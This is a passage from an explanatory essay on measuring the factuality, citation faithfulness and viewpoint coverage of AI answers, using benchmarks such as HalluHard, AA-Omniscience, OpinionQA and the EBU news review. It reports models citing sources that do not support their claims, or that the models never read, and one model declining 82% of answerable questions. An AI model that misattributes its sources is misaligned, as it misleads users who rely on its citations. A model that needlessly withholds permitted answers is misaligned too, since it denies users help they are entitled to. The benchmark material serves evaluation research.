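| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |
| o4 mini | 29.3% | 20.5% |

Knowing facts and keeping to a document are evidently different abilities. OpenAI's o3 answered far more questions from stored knowledge than Gemini 2.5 Flash did, but kept to the document about half as often. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than its predecessor on knowing facts and five points lower on keeping to a document.

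As of March 2026, GPT-5.2 led the document test with 76.17%, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. Google DeepMind (2024) reported a higher top score, 83.6%, when the test launched that year. But the first version used different judges and instructions, so the drop doesn't mean that models have got worse.

If each claim independently has a 97% chance of support, a response with ten claims passes 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰). A score of 74% therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of a model's claims lack support.

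The judges' mistakes also affect the scores. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges with people's ratings of 320 responses. Their published rates imply that people rated 252 responses as faithful and 68 as unfaithful. GPT-5 caught 46 of the 68 unfaithful responses but also rejected 69 of the 252 faithful ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected fewer faithful responses (42) but also caught fewer unfaithful ones (33). At those rates, a model that was always faithful to the document would score about 78%, barely more than GPT-5.2 did. This is a rough estimate because the judges' error rates probably vary with the model being judged, but it suggests that the top models may be closer to the highest score achievable in practice than their scores imply.

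### Citations from the web

A harder and more realistic test lets a model find its own sources. For *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote or collected 950 questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, many of them on obscure points. The model answers a question and two follow-ups, and has to cite sources for its factual claims. Except on programming questions, an LLM judge then samples five claims from each answer and searches for the cited sources, reading the full text where necessary.

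A claim fails if its source doesn't exist as described or doesn't support the claim. In one example, a model cited a real paper about a set of test questions and described the questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge, but according to the paper, the answers should not change over time. The table shows the share of claims that failed.

| Model | Law | Research | Medical guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
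| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% |

Web search greatly reduced the failures on research and medicine, but the best system still failed on about three claims in ten. In most of the remaining failures, the citation led to a real source that didn't contain the claimed details. On research questions with web search, GPT-5.2's references were wrong for 6.4% of claims, and its content was unsupported for 51.6%. For Claude, the figures were 7.0% and 29.5%. Some of these failures happened because the models couldn't open PDFs and so wrote about papers they hadn't been able to read in full.

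The questions are deliberately difficult, so an ordinary user would probably see fewer unsupported claims. But the judge extracts only claims with a reference, so uncited factual statements don't lower a model's score.

### Agreement between LLM judges and people

All these scores depend on LLM judges, because checking by hand is slow. Two graduate students needed about ten hours to check just over 120 claims for Fan and colleagues. The table shows how often the LLM judges agreed with people.

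| Source | Decision | Judge | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thakur and colleagues | Full, partial or no support for a sentence | GPT-4o | 56% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Whether a whole response is faithful | GPT-5 | 72% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Whether a whole response is faithful | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Which kind of error a sentence contains, if any | GPT-5 mini | 76% |
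| Fan and colleagues | Whether a source supports a claim | GPT-5 mini | 88% |

These percentages are hard to compare because some decisions are easier to get right by luck. A judge that approved every response in Cheng and colleagues' sample would have agreed with people 79% of the time, more often than either real judge. The last two rows also come from small samples of 50 sentences and about 120 claims.

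The largest comparison, by Thakur and colleagues, used 45 systems from the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference. Trained assessors and GPT-4o each labelled 6,742 pairs of a sentence and the first passage it cited. Their labels matched 56% of the time, which is only moderate agreement, since random labels in the same proportions would have matched about 34% of the time. GPT-4o was also more lenient, finding no support in 1,211 pairs compared with the assessors' 2,338.

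Agreement rose to 72% on a second set of questions, where the assessors could see GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. Some of that rise probably comes from assessors deferring to GPT-4o's label.

The assessors were not always right either. Another person re-examined 537 cases where GPT-4o and an assessor had disagreed, and agreed with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original assessor only about a third of the time. In one case, the assessor had found no support for a sentence that gave the ages of Taylor Swift and a boyfriend as 19, although the passage stated both ages. A second language model, Llama 3.1, agreed with GPT-4o far more than with the assessors. Both models may have been right, or they may make similar mistakes, in which case a panel of LLM judges is a weaker safeguard than it seems.

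LLM judges are more reliable for ranking systems than for deciding a single case. When Thakur and colleagues averaged the scores for each system, GPT-4o and the assessors put roughly 90% of pairs of systems in the same order. Vectara, a company that has published a faithfulness leaderboard since 2023, is trying to improve its judge by giving it examples of errors that people have labelled, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*.

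### Legal research tools

Lawyers' research tools search collections of cases, statutes and commentary that professional editors curate and keep up to date. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations from its AI tool. Magesh, Surani and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested that claim in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) by putting more than 200 legal questions to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without retrieval, but each still hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

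The researchers judged correctness and groundedness separately. An answer was correct if it was true and relevant, and grounded if its main legal claims cited sources that supported them. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that didn't support the claim. This included correct answers with misleading citations, since a lawyer might repeat the citation in court.

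The reverse case, a wrong answer with a genuine source, is harder for a faithfulness test to catch. When asked how American courts should review abortion laws, Lexis+ AI gave the standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a 1992 Supreme Court decision. The answer was wrong because the Court overruled *Casey* in 2022, although the decision does set out that standard. An authoritative collection of law necessarily contains many outdated statements, so a system has to identify which statements are still true.

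HalluHard is a newer test that takes most of its legal questions from Magesh and colleagues' study. About a third of the legal claims from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 failed even with web search, and searching didn't help GPT-5.2. Stronger models alone had therefore not solved the problem. The results can't show whether the specialist tools have improved, because these are general models using the open web, and Fan and colleagues counted single claims where the earlier study counted whole answers.

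### How a system chooses its citations

A citation can pass every check even if the model did not get its answer from the cited passage. The model may answer from stored knowledge and then cite a retrieved passage that happens to agree. Lewis and colleagues' early retrieval system, for example, answered some questions correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer. If one of the passages had contained it, a support check would have attributed the answer to that passage.

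Removing the cited passage and repeating the question gives a better indication. If the system still makes the same claim, the passage probably wasn't necessary, although another passage may have supplied the same information. Attaching a source afterwards, as people also do, is harmless when the source is sound, but it can hide that a model chose its conclusion first and ignored opposing passages.

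The support score also doesn't show why a system cited one passage instead of another. Abolghasemi (2026), in *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, tested whether models prefer sources with human authors. Each of the 1,000 questions came with a set of passages, only one of which contained the answer. Llama 3 rewrote the passages without changing their content, so each had a human and an AI version. The models then answered with the passages labeled "Human" or "LLM", either correctly or with the labels swapped.

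The measure of bias compares how well a model cites the right passage under the two ways of labelling it:

$$\text{bias} = \bar{M}_{\text{right passage labelled human}} - \bar{M}_{\text{right passage labelled AI}}$$

Here $\bar{M}$ is average citation precision or recall, and the other passages always carry the opposite label. A positive result means the model favours passages labelled as human. All three models favoured them, by 5 to 16 points in precision and 7 to 18 in recall. The bias appeared even when the "human" passage was really the AI version, so the label must have caused it.

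Swapping the labels changed the answers much less than the citations. When the correct passages were written by humans, Llama 3's citation precision fell from 59.9% to 44.8%, but its rate of correct answers fell only from 79.0% to 76.2%. Its choice of citations was therefore partly separate from its ability to find the answer. The models tested are old, with the GPT-4 version dating from 2023, so the size of the bias may be different in current models.

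In this experiment, Abolghasemi could detect the preference because only one passage was right. In the remedy archive, hundreds of passages contain the same favourable claim. A system could cite only those signed by doctors and ignore those signed by customers, and its citation precision would still be 100%. The reader would get a false impression of who supports the remedy.

### A perfect score on a false archive

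In the earlier example, four favourable passages led a system to answer that the remedy relieves joint pain, although large trials had found otherwise. If every claim in that false answer is correctly cited, it scores 100% for faithfulness, citation precision and citation recall. The accurate answer, drawn from the system's stored knowledge, scores zero because none of the four passages supports it.

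If somebody replaced "relieves" with "worsens" throughout the archive, the system would give the opposite answer and score 100% again. At most one of the two answers can be true, but the procedure can't show which, because it checks answers only against the archive. That would take evidence that doesn't depend on the archive, such as a trial in patients.

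## How is an answer checked against the world beyond its sources?

To check whether an answer is true, evaluators compare it with a reference answer they have good reason to think correct. If the enthusiast who built the remedy archive also wrote the answer key from it, a system that repeated the archive would score 100% whether or not the remedy worked. Someone who had no part in choosing the corpus must therefore write the reference answers, using evidence selected in some other way. For the herbal remedy, joint specialists could write the key from published trials.

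Well-known tests don't always meet this condition. For the stored-knowledge part of the FACTS suite, Cheng and colleagues kept only questions whose answers Wikipedia explicitly supports. That was sensible for testing recall, because most models have probably trained on Wikipedia. But the questions would be a poor way to compare a system that searches Wikipedia with one that searches Grokipedia, because a system that repeated a mistake from Wikipedia would be marked correct.

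### Two hundred answers from the remedy archive

Suppose a system answers 200 patient questions by searching the remedy archive. An LLM judge compares each answer with the retrieved passages to test faithfulness, and with the specialists' answer key to test accuracy.

| | Judged true | Judged false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 117 | 63 | 180 |
| Unfaithful | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 129 | 71 | 200 |

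The system is 90% faithful but only 64.5% accurate. Of its false answers, 63 (89%) are faithful, so removing every unfaithful answer would leave most of the errors.

With only 200 questions, chance also affects the result. The usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.645 \times 0.355}{200}} \approx 0.066$$

or about 6.6 percentage points either way. This assumes that the questions are a random sample of what patients ask, and that the judge makes no mistakes.

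Judges do make mistakes, but evaluators can correct for them if people recheck a sample of the verdicts. Suppose the specialists find that the judge accepts 95% of true answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 80% of false ones (its specificity). If $p$ is the real share of true answers, the share the judge accepts is

$$q = 0.95p + 0.20(1 - p)$$

because the judge also accepts 20% of the false answers. Solving for $p$ gives

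$$p = \frac{q + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.645 + 0.80 - 1}{0.95 + 0.80 - 1} \approx 0.59$$

The real accuracy is therefore about 59%, or 119 true answers instead of 129. The judge wrongly accepted about 16 false answers and wrongly rejected about six true ones. If its error rates are the same for faithful answers, the number that are faithful but false rises from 63 to 72.

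Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect screening tests. It widens the margin of error from 6.6 points to 8.8, because the margin is also divided by 0.75. The result also depends heavily on the judge's specificity. The corrected accuracy would be 53% if the specificity were 70%, and 64% if it were 90%. Rechecking 50 false answers would estimate the specificity only to within about 11 points, so the specialists need to recheck many of them.

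### The same questions to three systems

An accuracy of 59% doesn't show that the archive caused the errors, since the model might do just as badly without it. To isolate the effect of the corpus, evaluators can ask the same questions of the base model, the model with the corpus, and the model with a broader or opposed corpus. In the remedy example, the third system could search a general medical library, or an archive of the same size with 800 sceptical passages and 200 favourable ones.

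Testing the base model shows how much difference the archive makes overall. Evaluators also need the broader or opposed corpus because adding any text can change a model's answers, as training on Graham and colleagues' balanced economics answers did. They must keep the prompt, the retriever and the amount of text or training the same, because differences in any of these would affect the result.

Asking both systems the same questions makes the comparison more precise. Suppose each system answers 200 questions, and the judge accepts 149 of the base model's answers (74.5%) and 129 answers (64.5%) from the system that searches the archive. If only the base model's answer was accepted on 35 questions, and only the archive system's on 15, the net loss is 20 answers, or 10 percentage points. The margin of error on that loss is about 6.8 points, but it would be about 9 points if each system had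 answered a different set of 200 questions.

If the judge accepts 160 answers from the version with the medical library, retrieval in general isn't the problem, so the archive probably is. If it accepts only 129, irrelevant or confusing passages may be making the model's answers worse with either collection.

The judge's errors also shrink the measured differences between systems. At the error rates above, a measured loss of 10 points corresponds to a real loss of about 13. That calculation fails if the judge's error rates differ between systems, for instance because it accepts wrong answers more often when they cite sources.

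### Politically aligned models

Reda, whose group at Brown University made the left-leaning and right-leaning models described earlier, later tested the accuracy of such models in a similar way. Korver, Mostagir and Reda (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Audit of Politically Aligned Large Language Models*, put the same 259 questions to base models and to left-aligned and right-aligned versions of them. To make the aligned versions, they fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3 and Mistral, on the data Reda's group built from partisan social media posts, and told seven models, including those two, to act as a left-wing or right-wing person.

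The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Of these, 90 were on politically sensitive subjects such as stereotypes, religion and conspiracies, and 169 on more general subjects such as law and economics. One question was which country Barack Obama was born in. A program compared each response with lists of acceptable and unacceptable answers and marked it according to the answer it most resembled.

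The right-aligned role-playing models were noticeably less accurate on the sensitive questions, particularly those about religion and conspiracies. Fine-tuning tended to lower accuracy more than role-playing did, and accuracy fell most in the version of Mistral trained on right-leaning posts. Korver and colleagues think this is probably because nobody had checked the posts for accuracy. But among the left-aligned models, the fine-tuned ones did better on the sensitive questions.

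Some of Mistral's decline may have had little to do with politics. Its score on multiple-choice logic questions fell from 50.6% to 26.6%, close to chance, after training on right-leaning posts, and to 45.0% after training on left-leaning ones. Llama 3's score instead fell more after left-leaning training (from 61.1% to 51.2%) than after right-leaning training (to 60.9%). Fine-tuning evidently damaged some of the models' general abilities, by different amounts. Without a version trained on politically neutral posts, it is hard to separate this damage from the effect of false claims in the training data.

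The paper also concludes that models with stronger political alignment are less truthful. Its correlations between political position and accuracy on the sensitive questions range from -0.51 to -0.60. But political position is scored from left to right, so the correlations show that accuracy fell as the models moved right, not that it fell as they moved away from the centre in either direction.

Even that finding depends on which misconceptions the test includes. The false answer to the question about Obama is "Kenya", a claim popular on the American right. If TruthfulQA contains more misconceptions popular on the right than on the left, it will make right-aligned models look worse. A model told to act as a right-wing person may also repeat such a claim because it fits the role. A fairer test would use equal numbers of misconceptions from each side, chosen by people with no stake in the result.

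### Short questions with known answers

Most tests of a model's general factual knowledge use short questions with a single correct answer and don't let the model search. OpenAI's SimpleQA, described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), has 4,326 such questions. Short answers are much easier to mark than long ones, which can contain dozens of claims. The paper leaves open whether a model that is more accurate in short answers is also more accurate in long ones.

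Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, reduced the set to 1,000 questions. The original had many similar questions, including 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They removed near-duplicates, corrected wrong reference answers and dropped questions on which the sources disagreed. They also gave many numerical answers an acceptable range. For the longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022 counts as correct. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 55.6, when they published the test in September 2025.

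The reference answers are less independent of the models' training data than they could be. Haas and colleagues removed 809 of the 2,664 questions left at one stage because their reference pages belonged to publishers that restrict AI use of their text. As described earlier, reputable news sites restrict AI crawlers far more often than unreliable ones do. The test is therefore probably a poor measure of accuracy on facts that only reputable news sites report. The most common references are established encyclopedias, which are also standard training material.

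The way a test treats unanswered questions can change which model comes out ahead. Haas and colleagues' score is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. AA-Omniscience, a test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, penalises wrong guesses more heavily. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define its main score as

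$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}$$

Here $c$ is the number of correct answers, $p$ partly correct ones, $i$ incorrect ones and $a$ questions the model declined to answer. The score runs from -100 to 100. A second measure, the hallucination rate, is $i / (p + i + a)$, the share of incorrect answers among all responses that weren't fully correct.

The table applies these measures to two imaginary models that each receive 100 questions.

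| | Answers everything | Declines 40 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 45 |
| Incorrect | 50 | 15 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 45% |
| F1 score | 50 | 56 |
| AA-Omniscience score | 0 | 30 |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 27% |

The model that answers every question gets slightly more right, but a user who can't check the answers would probably be better off with the model that leaves some questions unanswered.

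When AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025, GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, meaning it answered 81% of the remaining questions wrongly instead of declining them. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions, and its score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was roughly -10. Claude 4.1 Opus had the top score, 4.8, with slightly lower accuracy (36%) and far fewer wrong answers. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, which is the score a model would get by declining every question.

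Scores have risen quickly since then. By early September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44 (Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*). Artificial Analysis then removed questions that had become too easy. On the new version, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 and gets 79% of the questions right (Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*). The score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so the model must get about 12% wrong. That is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get fully right, even though models are prompted to answer only if they are confident.

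A model can get a low hallucination rate without knowing much, by declining most of the questions it can't answer. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate on the new version, at 4%, but LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, comes third with 8%.

The research organisation Epoch AI uses nearly the opposite prompt for SimpleQA Verified. Since August 2026, it has told models, "This is a guessing game, not a test", and asked for their best guess. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* reports that before the change, when models were given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2% of the time. The new prompt cut the average rate of declining from 15% to under 1% in the models Epoch AI retested. Its results are therefore a better measure of what a model knows, while AA-Omniscience better tests whether a model recognises what it doesn't know.

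A model might learn some new facts from the remedy archive, but the archive might also lead it to answer medical questions that it used to decline. Accuracy alone would not show that change, so a comparison of corpora should report correct, incorrect and declined answers separately.

Models may also have trained on the test questions. Epoch AI suspects this of one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps others private. Across 86 models, average scores on the two sets differed by 0.2 points, which suggests that training on the public questions has had little effect on most of its results.

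### Long answers, one claim at a time

Evaluators check a long answer by splitting it into claims, as they do when measuring faithfulness, but they look for evidence outside the system's own sources. Sewon Min and colleagues introduced an influential version of this method in *FActScore* (2023). They had models write short biographies, split each one into "atomic facts" and calculated the share that Wikipedia supported. ChatGPT scored 58%. A system that searches Wikipedia would have an advantage on this test, and a true statement that Wikipedia doesn't mention would count as unsupported.

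SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues presented in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), searches the web instead. A language model splits the answer into facts and rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own. It then sends several queries to Google Search for each fact and decides whether the results support it. SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts. When the researchers examined 100 disagreements, they judged SAFE correct in 76 of them.

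Wei and colleagues also wanted to stop models from scoring well with very short answers. They combined precision, the share of facts that the search results support, with a measure of length:

$$P = \frac{S}{S + N} \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right) \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K}$$

Here $S$ is the number of supported facts, $N$ is the number of unsupported ones and $K$ is the number of facts we assume a reader wants. If $K$ is 40, an answer with 20 supported facts and five unsupported ones scores 0.62, while one with two supported facts and no unsupported ones scores 0.10. But the formula only counts facts, so an answer made up of 40 accurate statements about where the remedy grows and how people prepare it would score 1, even if it never mentioned the failed trials.

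*VeriScore*, a 2024 successor, leaves out statements that no search could verify, such as advice.

An open search is independent of the remedy archive only if it returns different material. In a data void, where little relevant material exists, the search may return the same enthusiasts' newsletters, and the checker will accept the claim that the remedy relieves joint pain.

Search results can also be less reliable than the chatbot answers they are used to check. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test in which the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had actually shelled. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false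 claims. The test didn't include an automatic fact-checker, which might have rejected some of the misleading results, but it is a reason not to treat search results as a neutral standard.

A judge that relies on its own stored knowledge can make a different kind of mistake, rejecting a true claim because it is unfamiliar. *We Called a Real Release a Hallucination* (Churchill, 2026) describes how a small company's AI news filter picked up an Anthropic announcement about a standard for connecting AI agents to laboratory equipment. The company flagged it as a probable hallucination because it sounded unlikely, but opening the source showed that it was real. Churchill argues that language models likewise reject real events that fall outside their knowledge. This is only one anecdote, but any judge whose training ended before the events in question clearly runs the same risk.

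Giving the judge a reference answer avoids much of this problem, because the judge then only has to compare two texts. Without a reference answer, people can recheck some of the verdicts and apply the correction for judge errors, but they need evidence the judge didn't use. If specialists recheck the remedy answers with the same search engine as the judge, they may accept the same false claims, which would make the judge's specificity look higher than it is.

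### News answers reviewed by journalists

Experts can assess an answer without a prepared answer key, and can notice problems that a key might omit. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised a large review of this kind. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The 30 main questions came from audiences, and the broadcasters collected the answers in 14 languages in May and June 2025.

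The journalists rated accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions to the broadcaster's reporting. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

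The widely reported 45% is the share of answers with at least one significant problem of any kind, not the share that were false. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and include cases where a correct statement has a missing or unsuitable link. Significant accuracy problems, including inaccurate quotations, affected 20%.

The questions also varied greatly in difficulty. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup, but in 47% of answers about the death toll from an earthquake in Myanmar. The toll was changing at the time, so a figure could match a recent article and already be out of date.

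The review was only partly independent of the assistants' sources. Each broadcaster told the assistants to use its reporting where possible, and its journalists then judged the answers. Those journalists are well qualified to spot a distorted quotation, but they may miss an error in the original reporting. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work. Having journalists from a different organisation recheck some of the answers would show how much these problems affected the judgements.

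In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. There doesn't seem to have been a newer round by July 2026, when Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 2025 figures. The assistants have changed a great deal since mid-2025, so those figures are a poor guide to their current error rates.

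### Omissions

An answer can leave out what the reader most needs to know even if every sentence in it is true. The EBU review included a context rating to catch such omissions, and 14% of answers had a significant problem with context. In one, about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical radio programme as if it were news. The reviewer from Radio France wrote that the answer had "zero context, nothing".

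To count what an answer omits, evaluators need a list of what it should contain. *Development and Evaluation of Assistive AI Systems for Assessing News Trustworthiness* (Zhang, 2026) describes such a list for AI systems that help readers decide whether to trust a news article. Experts researched each article on the open web, listed the questions a careful reader should ask, and weighted them by importance. On average, the best system's questions covered only about a third of the weighted total. Once a system had a useful question, it could find documents about it comparatively easily.

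The same method would work for the remedy. Suppose the specialists give a weight of 1 to how people take it, 1 to what it is meant to treat, 4 to the large trials that found no benefit over a placebo, and 2 to the medicines it can interfere with. An accurate answer that covers only the first two points gets 2 out of 8, or 25%. Adding ten true stories from satisfied customers wouldn't raise the score. But if the enthusiast set the weights, the same answer might get full marks, so the choice of reference matters as much here as it does for single facts.

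Meta's researchers have also developed GAMUT, a test of whether answers are complete, because they think checking for false statements isn't enough (Sina's *Meta AI提出全新评测框架GAMUT* (2026)).

Checklists are worse at detecting selective emphasis. An answer could describe the customers' stories for five paragraphs, mention the failed trials in its last sentence, and still get credit for the trials. A better test would be to have people read only the answer, then ask them how likely the remedy is to work. If most of them think it probably works, the answer has misled them even though it is accurate and complete.

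### Disputed questions

Tests of factual accuracy usually leave out disputed questions. Haas and colleagues dropped questions when reliable sources gave different answers, which makes marking easier but removes many of the questions on which a selected corpus could do the most harm. Evaluators can keep such questions if the answer key describes the state of the evidence. If two good trials of a remedy have conflicting results, the correct answer is that the results conflict, and an answer that confidently reports only one of them is wrong.

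An answer can be checked against the world only when evidence could settle the question in principle. "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", one of the questions in the EBU review, depends partly on facts about Hungary's courts and elections and partly on what a person means by "dictator". Specialists can write an answer key for the facts, but on the meaning of the word, evaluators can only compare the answer with the range of views people hold.

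## How is it measured whether answers represent the range of views?

Hungarian voters, people in other countries, political scientists and writers of books on Hungary would probably disagree about whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator. An answer that represents one of these groups well may represent the others badly, so an evaluator has to choose a population before measuring.

The result can depend on what the answers are compared with. In the earlier example, 30% of joint specialists think the herbal remedy works. Suppose a national poll puts the figure at 60% and surveys in the rest of the world average 45%. A system that tells 80% of its users that the remedy works matches the remedy archive exactly but overstates support by 20 percentage points among the national public, 35 in the rest of the world and 50 among specialists. The published literature isn't a safe substitute for a poll of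 specialists, because journals tend to publish positive results more readily than negative ones, and a few prolific authors can dominate a small subject.

Evaluators also have to decide what "represent" means, because matching the distribution of opinion and covering the range of views need different tests. Suppose 70% of the public think health insurance should pay for the remedy and 30% think it shouldn't. A model that answers "yes" to seven users in ten and "no" to the other three matches the distribution exactly, but each user gets only one side. If the model instead explains both positions to everyone, it covers the range of views without showing which is more common.

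### Matching a distribution of opinion

Pollsters already measure what a population thinks, so Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave language models questions that the Pew Research Center had already put to Americans. Their test, OpinionQA, has 1,498 multiple-choice questions, with the answers of the whole sample and of 60 groups such as Democrats, Mormons and people over 65. For each question, the researchers recorded the probability a model gave to each option and compared this distribution with the public's:

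$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\text{WD}}{N - 1}$$

Here $N$ is the number of options, leaving out refusals, and WD is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement that turns one distribution into the other. Moving 10% of the answers by one option counts as 0.1, and by two options as 0.2. The largest possible distance is $N - 1$, so the score runs from 0 to 1. The researchers average it over all the questions.

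Suppose a question has four options, from "not at all" to "a great deal". The public's answers are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and the model's are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. To turn the model's distribution into the public's, we move 30% of the answers three steps, from the first option to the last (0.9), and 10% of them one step, from the second to the third (0.1). The distance is 1.0 and the largest possible distance is 3, so the score is 1 - 1/3, or 0.67.

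Santurkar and colleagues chose this distance because it takes the order of the options into account. If everyone in a survey chose "a great deal", a model that always chose the option next to it would score 0.67, and one that always chose "not at all" would score 0. A measure that ignores order would give both models the same score.

The same score can still describe very different models. The table compares four possible models with the public in the example.

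| Model's answers | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The public's percentages in reverse | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Always the fourth option, the public's favourite | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Always the third option | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| 25% for each option | 0.5 | 0.83 |

The model that picks at random gets the best score, which may partly explain one of the study's results. Of two OpenAI models, ada, a small early model, scored between 0.79 and 0.82 for the five ideological groups, which ranged from very conservative to very liberal. The other, text-davinci-003, which had further training on human feedback, scored between 0.66 and 0.72. It typically gave one option a probability above 99%, including on approval of Joe Biden, while people within a group usually disagree to some extent. On contentious subjects, its answers matched the most common view among liberals and moderates but not the variety of views within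 those groups.

All nine models in the study matched the whole public's opinions less closely than any of the 60 groups did. These models are long obsolete. Santurkar and colleagues call their test a probe rather than a benchmark because a model that perfectly matched public opinion would also reproduce the public's prejudices.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from two international surveys. The paper scores a model by comparing its answers with the average answers of each country. It uses the Jensen-Shannon distance instead of the Wasserstein distance. Both compare two distributions, but the Jensen-Shannon distance ignores the order of the answer options.

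By default, the tested Anthropic model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some countries in Europe and South America. They were also much more one-sided than people's answers anywhere. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of about 1%, whereas 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose that answer.

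When asked to answer as a Russian would, the model gave answers closer to Russian opinion overall, but some were caricatures. For example, it called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 74% of the time, compared with about 31% of real Russians. When the questions were in Russian but named no country, its answers were still closest to those of people in the United States, Canada and some European countries. This is compatible with Waight and colleagues' finding that models favour the Chinese government more when asked in Chinese, because a language can shift a model's answers without making them typical of the people who speak it.

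### Covering the range of reasonable views

A coverage test first needs a list of the views that a good answer should include. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, pairs two measures:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{listed views in the answer}}{\text{all listed views}} \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{\text{listed views in the answer}}{\text{all views in the answer}}$$

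If the list has six views and an answer presents four, two of them on the list, its coverage is 2/6 (33%) and its validity is 2/4 (50%). If only coverage were measured, a model could raise its score by adding every position it could generate. According to the survey, both results depend on who proposed the views, who judged them defensible, and how those judges handled disagreement.

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) based their list of viewpoints on opinions from the public. They recruited 1,208 people who roughly matched the American population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person wrote a short opinion on three of 60 questions, voted on other people's opinions, and rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented their own view. A program grouped people who had voted similarly, and each group counted as one viewpoint.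 An answer covered a viewpoint if that group's average rating was at least 4.

The program found six viewpoints on whether to tighten gun control or protect gun rights. An answer that represents only two of them, support for stricter laws (about 61% of participants) and a mixed position (about 5%), has a coverage of 0.33. If each viewpoint is weighted by its share of participants, the same answer scores about 0.66.

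The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on average when all viewpoints counted equally. The score rose only to 0.69 when a viewpoint counted as covered if any model covered it. When viewpoints were weighted by their number of supporters, the average was 0.48, and only DeepSeek V3 beat an imaginary model that covers just the largest group's viewpoint on every question (0.52).

These scores probably understate how many views the answers contained. Participants rated whether an answer represented their perspective, so an answer that mentioned a position briefly, or explained it in words its supporters disliked, could fail. This test is demanding, but it may be the right one for users who hold the view.

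Other researchers have used different sources for the list of viewpoints. PluralEval takes its list from natural online discussions, according to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026). This avoids paying a panel, but it represents only people who choose to post.

### Writing requests from real users

Few people ask a chatbot to fill in a survey, but many ask it to write something. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) takes 212 political issues and 3,916 request templates from real conversations with chatbots. One template is "write me a poeem about", with the user's spelling. Combining each template with neutral, favourable and unfavourable versions of each issue gives 2,490,576 prompts.

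A language model classifies the stance of each response on a five-step scale from only favourable to only unfavourable. The researchers say a tested model has a clear default stance on an issue if at least half of its responses to the neutral version of that issue fall on the same step.

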